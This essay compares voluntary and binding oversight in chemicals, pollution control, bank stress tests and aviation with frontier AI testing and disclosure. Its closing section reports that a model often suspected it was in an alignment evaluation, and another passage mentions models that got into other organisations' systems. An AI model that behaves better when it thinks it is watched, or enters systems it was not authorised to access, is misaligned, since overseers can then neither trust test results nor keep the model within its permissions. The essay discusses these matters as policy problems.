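Volunteering can also make a company easier to scrutinize. For example, only pipeline operators that identified critical facilities could expect a TSA review. An AI company that gives government testers access to its models likewise shows them where its safeguards are weak.

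Finally, if a few careful companies improve the public's opinion of a whole industry, their careless competitors can benefit without making the same effort. Those competitors may even join the scheme to look careful, which seems to have happened in the chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

A leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association did not require outside checks or expel anyone for falling short.

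King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with the toxic emissions data that US factories must report by law. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

Large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the main analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that membership helped and weaker reason to think it did harm.

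The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to firms outside it and increased the pressure on them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it.

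The results for accidents were different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study by the same two economists, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 by another method. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant, while much of the harm from its pollution falls on its neighbours. Firms may need less outside pressure to fix problems that harm them directly.

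The association later added outside verification and a way to discipline members. Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, reported in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that these changes seemed to have helped, and that the programme had raised chemical firms' share prices by reducing public concern. In preliminary results from Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), outside certification seemed to reduce members' emissions relative to other plants', but members still polluted more and their emissions did not start falling any faster.

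### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The EPA aimed to reduce national releases from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 companies, of which 1,294 joined. A company that missed its target or dropped out faced no penalty.

In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) followed 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. They found that by 1995, joining the EPA's voluntary program had reduced the chance of an inspection in a given year by about 26% and the chance of an enforcement action by about 44%. The EPA had promised that joining would be "enforcement neutral", so volunteers would get no relief from normal enforcement. The estimates allowed for differences in pollution, so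 they do not simply reflect inspectors leaving cleaner plants alone. The effect on enforcement was uneven, though, and not statistically significant in 1993 or 1994.

Firms that had recently faced inspections or enforcement were more likely to join, as one would expect if they hoped for lighter treatment. So were firms in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which fits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory. There was less evidence that firms joined to raise rivals' costs. Firms that spent more on research were somewhat more likely to join, but that could be because research also makes it cheaper to cut pollution. Industry concentration made no clear difference.

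Economists disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution. Participants' releases fell by 59.3% between 1990 and 1996, compared with 42.9% for non-participants, but the firms that joined may have been planning larger cuts anyway. Innes and Sam tried to correct for this and still estimated that the programme cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme.

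In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) then compared 2,034 individual plants owned by 197 participating firms. Plants that had made their own commitment did not cut their releases more than the rest. This comparison could miss part of the programme's effect, because a firm that had promised cuts might make them at any of its plants.

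There is also evidence that participants changed how they worked. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* found them 38% more likely to adopt practices that prevent pollution. But *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, which covered about 12,000 plants, found that the higher rates lasted after 1995 only for recycling, recovery and treatment, not for reducing pollution at its source. A 2007 review of voluntary programmes in *Resources*, an environmental policy magazine, found no convincing evidence of dramatic improvements and advised against relying on such programmes where the public wants major changes in behaviour.

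The 33/50 studies provide stronger evidence that volunteers benefited than that the public did. Officials who want a scheme to succeed have a reason to treat the firms that join it leniently, whether or not the rules provide for it.

### Two years after the first AI testing agreements

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had given the US government access to their models for almost two years. Given the restrictions that June, they do not appear to have received lighter treatment in return. Officials might have been harsher on a company that refused testing, but no leading developer has publicly refused.

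The two companies' relations with the Pentagon also differed too much for early access to explain them.

Early participants seem to have only modest influence over the testing itself. The Trump administration renegotiated the agreements to suit its priorities. In August 2026 it invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to discuss its new testing framework, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks*. Yet Google had signed a testing agreement only that May, and CSIS does not list Meta among the companies with one. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing a Politico story, reported that in June industry representatives were wary of even asking the White House to explain its policy because they feared export controls.

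Any effect of early participation on sales cannot be separated from the effect of model quality. Anthropic's testing agreement did not protect its revenue while Fable 5 was unavailable.

### A federal test as a selling point

The incentives to join the 2026 framework are also unclear. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* describes unanswered questions about what developers get in exchange for giving early access, and raises doubts that the scheme will work without better answers. The executive order offers developers no legal protection if a tested model later causes harm.

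Buyers might supply the missing reward for taking part. Banks, insurers and government contractors already ask technology suppliers for security reviews and penetration test results. PYMNTS suggests that they could also ask for the federal assessment, which would in effect make it a requirement for developers that want their business.

But a bank learns very little from being told that the government tested a model. The bank would need to know which abilities the testers examined, what weaknesses they found, what the developer did about them and whether the developer had changed the model since the test. Because the framework is secret, the developer may not be able to provide this information. Even complete information would not show whether the model was safe to connect to that bank's payment system and customer data.

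The signal could also mislead buyers about smaller developers. Only models with strong cyber capabilities qualify for the assessment, so a bank that insisted on a federally tested model could rule out a weaker and possibly safer one.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

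Independent evaluators would assess the models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out the main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
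- To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to its view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks.

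Hashim thinks the draft has good provisions on companies' security and on automated AI research but is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

After the export controls in June, Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved. The requirement for an "imminent" risk is harder to defend, because a model might help someone build a biological weapon over many months without anyone knowing until it was too late.

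The draft roughly fits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory, with a mild law in place of voluntary action. If Congress passed it, states could not go further and the Commerce Department could not tighten the standards, so critics would have to persuade Congress to act again. The draft does not look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs, because cheap, self-certified audits would burden them very little.

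Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. He said the draft went to a small number of congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted in law (statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino also called the language on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Mowshowitz answered that even an opening offer sets expectations, and that Anthropic's was far too low.

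In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that Amodei had not read the legislative text and thought the team that wrote it had gone beyond its task.

The episode shows that Anthropic can get its ideas in front of legislators, though this may be due more to its size and expertise than to the testing agreement. It has not yet got what it wanted, because all three proposals in Congress that December would leave stronger state laws in force.

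### Size thresholds and open-weight models

A compulsory test can hurt small developers even if the same rule applies to everyone. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of it, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. Some small companies would leave the market or never enter it.

California largely avoids this by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. At that size, the same $5 million would be 1% of revenue. The threshold makes it harder for large companies to use the law against start-ups, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's income. A small company that trained an extremely capable model would escape those duties. A threshold based only on computation would cover that company, but could also cost it a lot. The government could reduce that burden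 by paying for small developers' tests.

Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models' weights, have less control over their models after release. OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies first because it kept the weights on its own servers. If an open-weight developer gave its weights to 20 companies, any of them could leak the model. The developer also could not obey a later order to shut the model down, because it would not control other people's copies.

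Rules that rely on staged releases and shutdown orders favour companies that keep their weights private, which gives those companies a commercial reason to support such rules. The extra burden on open-weight developers may still be justified. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and nobody can recall it, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models.

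## What happens to candour when results carry consequences

A firm usually knows more about its weaknesses than its overseer does, and it has a reason to hide them if a bad result would cost it money. Studies suggest that banks understate their risks most when accurate reporting would cost them the most money. But firms also withheld a great deal under voluntary schemes, so making a test binding may reduce candour less than critics fear.

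### Trading losses that banks did not predict

Banks must hold capital against losses on the securities and currencies they trade. Under the international rules of the 2000s, they could work out how much using their own models, which produce a figure called value at risk. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $100 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100.

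The rules scaled this figure to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of 10, then multiplied the result by at least three. A bank reporting $100 million therefore needed about $949 million of capital. The multiplier rose if the bank's losses exceeded the reported figure on five or more days in a year, and reached four at ten days.

Suppose the bank's true figure is $100 million but it reports $80 million. Its requirement falls to $759 million, $190 million less than if it had reported honestly. If it then has ten breaches, it must hold $1,012 million, only $63 million more than the honest requirement. A bank that is short of capital today might well take that chance, especially since the understatement could go unnoticed in calm markets.

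Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for this behaviour at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Accurate reports should produce about 0.63 breaches in a quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk the bank takes, because a riskier bank should report a higher figure. The average across 497 quarterly observations was 0.54. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter.

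The comparison accounted for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit them all. A bank's model might still have deteriorated just as its capital ran low, so Begley and colleagues also looked at the threshold where penalties begin. A bank with four breaches in a year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which brings closer supervision and a higher multiplier. A bank with five already faces much of that penalty, so it has less reason to avoid another. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it, a larger jump than slightly worse models would explain.

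Banks with little equity also reported figures that responded less to recent market swings, so they may have chosen convenient assumptions about volatility. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova similarly found that banks with little equity chose less conservative modelling methods.

In the easier years from 2002 to 2006, the same banks averaged only 0.09 breaches a quarter, which suggests they overstated their risk. The average rose to 1.52 between 2007 and 2009. Volatile markets explain some of the increase, but the link between low equity and breaches was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. Supervisors therefore got the least reliable figures during periods of stress, when they most needed good ones.

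### Loss models that changed between stress tests

In the European Union's stress tests, banks apply their own models to a common scenario, and supervisors then challenge the results. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, compared the 2014 and 2016 tests, using published loss rates to estimate how each bank's model converted growth, inflation and unemployment into loan losses. They estimated that if the banks had applied their 2014 models to the 2016 scenario and loans, their projected credit losses would have been about 28% higher.

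The banks that the new scenario would have hurt most were the ones whose model changes reduced projected losses most. Suppose a bank's old model projects losses of €10 billion under the 2014 scenario and €13 billion under the 2016 one, and its new model brings the 2016 figure down to €10.5 billion. Banks may have good reasons to update a model, and one such result could be a coincidence, but the same pattern across many banks looks like an effort to keep results steady. For the ten banks that gained most from the changes, the reduction in projected losses averaged 15% of their common equity tier 1 capital.

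The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors considered its results when they set capital requirements. Europe's simulated cyberattacks also have no pass mark. Banks still have an incentive to look good in such tests if the findings affect what they must do.

Investors seem to have understood that the model changes had not made the banks' loans safer. Share prices rose more at banks whose changes had cut their projected losses, but so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt, which should have fallen if the loans were safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements and larger payouts to shareholders.

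Kok, Müller and Pancaro (2019), in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks’ risk-taking*, repeated the analysis with confidential ECB data on 85 banks and found the same pattern. They also acknowledged that Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute had objected that the method ignores each bank's starting default rate, which influences its later losses. The published results also include corrections by supervisors, though the pattern largely held in the banks' original submissions. The evidence of gaming is therefore fairly strong, but the 28% figure is less certain. An earlier study, on which Niepmann and Stebunovs built their method, found the 2011 and 2014 tests informative and unbiased.

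The banks that adjusted their models most were those whose 2014 models had predicted losses best. Supervisors appear to have concentrated on weaker banks, whose models tended to improve, while stronger banks' models tended to get worse.

### What closer checking changed

The ECB checks banks' projections in three rounds over several months. It compares them with its own models and with other banks' figures, and asks banks to explain or correct any large difference. Kok and colleagues compared 63 banks that took the 2016 test with 69 smaller ones that did not. In the following year, the tested banks reduced the average riskiness of their lending, measured by the weights used in capital rules, by about 4.2 percentage points relative to the others. The reduction was larger at banks that supervisors had questioned more intensively.

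This result concerns how much risk banks took, so it does not show that questioning made their reports more honest. The ECB also has an interest in finding that its own checks work. But in a later version of the study, *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2023), neither higher capital charges nor the publicity around the test had a similar effect, and scrutiny worked only at banks with a strong risk management culture. Informed, repeated questioning may influence banks in ways that penalties and publication do not.

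The Federal Reserve avoids much of the problem because it uses its own models, with the same parameters for every bank, and banks cannot adjust them. A bank can still change what it owns to suit the test, as some did with recession hedges.

### Did candour fall, or was it never high?

None of these studies follows firms from a voluntary test to a binding one. The closest evidence is a German study by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, which Niepmann and Stebunovs cite. When a new rule let German banks use their own credit models to set their capital requirements, the banks that did so projected lower losses. This suggests a firm's estimates become more optimistic once money depends on them.

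But voluntary and unchecked reporting also has a poor record. Before compliance audits began, most owners of American power plants listed no critical assets, and one defence supplier reported a security score 246 points higher than the one its consultant later gave it. When IMF assessments were voluntary, some of the countries most important to the world's financial system declined them.

Refusals like these make volunteers look like a better source of information than they are. Suppose 100 firms have ten serious weaknesses each. Thirty join a voluntary scheme and disclose eight each, so the overseer learns of 240 weaknesses. A law then requires all 100 to take part, and each firm discloses only five. The overseer now learns of 500 weaknesses, more than twice as many, even though the original volunteers are much less candid. However, the three weaknesses that each volunteer stops disclosing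 might be its worst.

King and Lenox could show that the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme was weak only because the law required American factories to report their toxic emissions. The case for compulsory reporting is strongest for facts that an official can demand and check, such as emissions or test logs. It is much weaker for an engineer's private doubts or a near miss, because an overseer who does not know about them cannot ask for them.

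### Paying for honesty with leniency

Bank supervisors have traditionally kept examination results secret so that bankers will speak frankly. Prescott's *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008) argues that publishing the results would make the information harder to collect. The Richmond Fed accepts publication for stress tests, because they are meant to reassure investors, but not necessarily for routine examinations. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues for publishing the ratings, on the grounds that outsiders cannot otherwise judge whether examinations are timely and thorough.

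Secrecy alone may not be enough to make a bank honest. As Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, points out, investors will notice if a supervisor orders a bank to raise capital, even if they never see the report behind the order. In Berlin's model, a weak bank therefore admits its weakness only if it has some chance of avoiding that order. The condition is:

*chance of avoiding the order after admitting weakness* ≥ (1 − *m*) × *chance of avoiding it after claiming strength*

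Here *m* is the probability that the supervisor's own check exposes a false claim. Suppose a bank that claims to be strong has to raise capital only if the check exposes its claim as false. If *m* is 60%, the supervisor must let at least 40% of the banks that admit weakness carry on without raising capital. If *m* is 90%, that minimum falls to 10%.

This leniency lets some weak banks operate with too little capital, and their lenders charge more for the risk. When the supervisor's test is inaccurate, the supervisor must be so lenient to get honest answers that publishing the results is more likely to be the better policy, even though bankers will then say less. Berlin assumes that the supervisor cannot punish lying harshly. With very large penalties, it could get honest answers with almost no leniency. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is closer to Berlin's assumption of limited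 penalties, at least for AI companies with billions in revenue.

### How much to publish

A regulator that has the results must still decide how much to tell the public. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, show why disclosing only some of the information may be best. Banks can insure one another against bad luck only while nobody knows which of them will need help. But if investors think that banks are weak on average, they may refuse to deal with any bank when the regulator discloses nothing.

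In a simplified example, five banks each need $10 billion of capital to stay in business, and the regulator expects them to have $14 billion, $12 billion, $9 billion, $7 billion and $4 billion. Each bank can sell its assets for what investors think they are worth.

| What the regulator publishes | What investors will pay | Banks that reach $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9.2 billion for each, the average of all five | 0 |
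| Every bank's figure | Each bank's own figure | 2 |
| A high score for the first four and a low score for the fifth | $10.5 billion for each of the first four, $4 billion for the fifth | 4 |

If the average were above $10 billion, the regulator could do best by publishing nothing. If banks knew their own strength, the one with $14 billion might refuse to sell for $10.5 billion, and the regulator would have to reveal more to keep it in the market.

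The argument does not transfer well to AI. A strong bank can share a weak bank's losses, but a safe AI model does not make a dangerous one safer, so a regulator has no similar reason to give both models the same score.

Regulators must also decide whether to tell banks how the test works. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, consider a bank that knows more than the regulator about a risky asset and wants to take more risk than is good for society. Suppose society benefits only if the asset would keep at least 70% of its value in a crisis. If the regulator reveals that its model predicts 80%, a bank that knows the true figure is 50% will buy the asset, knowing it will pass. If the regulator keeps its model secret, that bank may hold back for fear of failing. But a bank that knows the true figure is 75% may also hold back, because the model might wrongly predict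 60%, and society then loses a good investment.

The regulator can reduce this excessive caution by making the secret test easier to pass. Leitner and Williams find that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure, though revealing part of the model can be better still. But full disclosure is better than full secrecy when one pass mark has to cover very different banks, because a test easy enough for a cautious bank would also let a reckless one pass.

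This gives some support to the Federal Reserve's decision in September 2026 to take public comments on its models, since the Fed applies one method to very different banks. But in the theory a bank either passes or fails, whereas the Fed's result now sets the size of a bank's capital requirement. The theory also supports one of the critics' worries, that banks will crowd into the same assets once they know how the regulator treats those assets.

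AI developers face the same uncertainty under the classified federal benchmark. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to score well, but a developer that cannot predict the result may delay a harmless product.

### Reports that officials promise not to punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

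The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting confidential reports of safety incidents in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and still runs the scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing its findings.

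A pilot who reports also gets some protection if the FAA discovers the mistake in another way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The pilot sent the report within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

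The scheme cannot show how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to report, but it is good at revealing hazards nobody had thought to look for.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers companies a similar bargain. It protects them from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hacker's server, in the ways the act allows. Before sharing, a firm must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Regulators may not use the shared information to punish a firm's lawful activities, but the act does not excuse poor security.

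Congress let the act expire at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and extended it in early 2026, but only until September 30 of that year. Information that firms shared while the act was in force stays protected, but short extensions make it risky to build a permanent sharing system around the act.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 calls for companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Regulators may not bring a case based solely on such a report. If a company doesn't report, the federal cybersecurity agency can subpoena the information, and prosecutors and regulators may then use what the company hands over. A company therefore does better by reporting promptly than by waiting for officials to find out. The duty depends on a detailed rule, but the agency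 missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule and set a new target of May 2026.

Frontier AI has no close equivalent. CAISI cannot punish developers, which makes it look a little like NASA, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. Even the ECB, which only partly separates its test managers from bank supervisors, keeps the people who learn of a weakness further from those who can act on it.

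### What AI companies write down

Before the law required AI companies to publish safety information, they did so unevenly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. But some companies gave government testers versions of their models with the safeguards removed, which is more than California's law requires.

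Since January 2026, that law's duty to publish risk summaries has made it harder for companies to say nothing, but they can remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The law exempts companies' confidential reports to the state from public records requests, but it does not give companies immunity for the failures they report.

Companies still disclosed some incidents after the duty began. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face became public although California's definition of an incident did not cover it, and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. These are weak tests of candour, though, because each case involved an outside organisation that might have noticed the intrusion itself. A bad result that only the developer knew about would be a better test, but outsiders cannot count how many of those go unreported.

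In the bank studies, a bank short of capital could choose a convenient assumption about volatility. An AI company can similarly choose how hard its testers try. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one success, while those who try 300 times have about a 95% chance. A company could therefore truthfully report that its testers saw no successes and still give readers the wrong impression. Supervisors can compare a bank's forecasts with its trading losses every day, but nobody can check estimates of the risk of a rare disaster that often.

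Companies also have reasons to keep fewer records. If a model later causes harm, the victims' lawyers can demand internal documents, and a memo that predicted the harm would be strong evidence that the company knew of the risk. An employee could also leak the memo, or officials might act on it, as they did after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. The next researchers who find such a weakness may prefer to tell only the developer.

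Securities law gives companies a reason to be accurate about safety, but also a reason to say less. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026, which exposes it to lawsuits from a much larger group of shareholders if its safety claims mislead them. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main rule against misleading investors covers half-truths but not pure silence. A duty to publish specific results matters more when silence would otherwise be the safest choice.

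### Employees as a second source

If a company keeps a bad result to itself, an employee may still report it. California's AI law protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report that they reasonably believe the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act.

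These rules give companies a reason to be honest, since any employee who has seen a hidden result could report it. But employees cannot report the result of a test that the company chose not to run. California also offers no reward comparable to the $851,000 that the whistleblower received in the case against the defence supplier MORSECORP, and someone who accuses a leading AI company may struggle to find another job in a small industry.

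### Models that recognise a test

An AI evaluation can mislead even when the company is completely honest, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Bank supervisors do not have this problem with loans, which perform the same whether or not anyone is examining them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This does not prove that the model behaved differently, but it makes good results harder to trust. Organisers of simulated cyberattacks keep the exercise secret from a bank's defenders for a similar reason. Evaluators could likewise make their tests look more like ordinary use, or they could study how models behave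 after release, but tests will be harder to disguise as models get better at spotting them.
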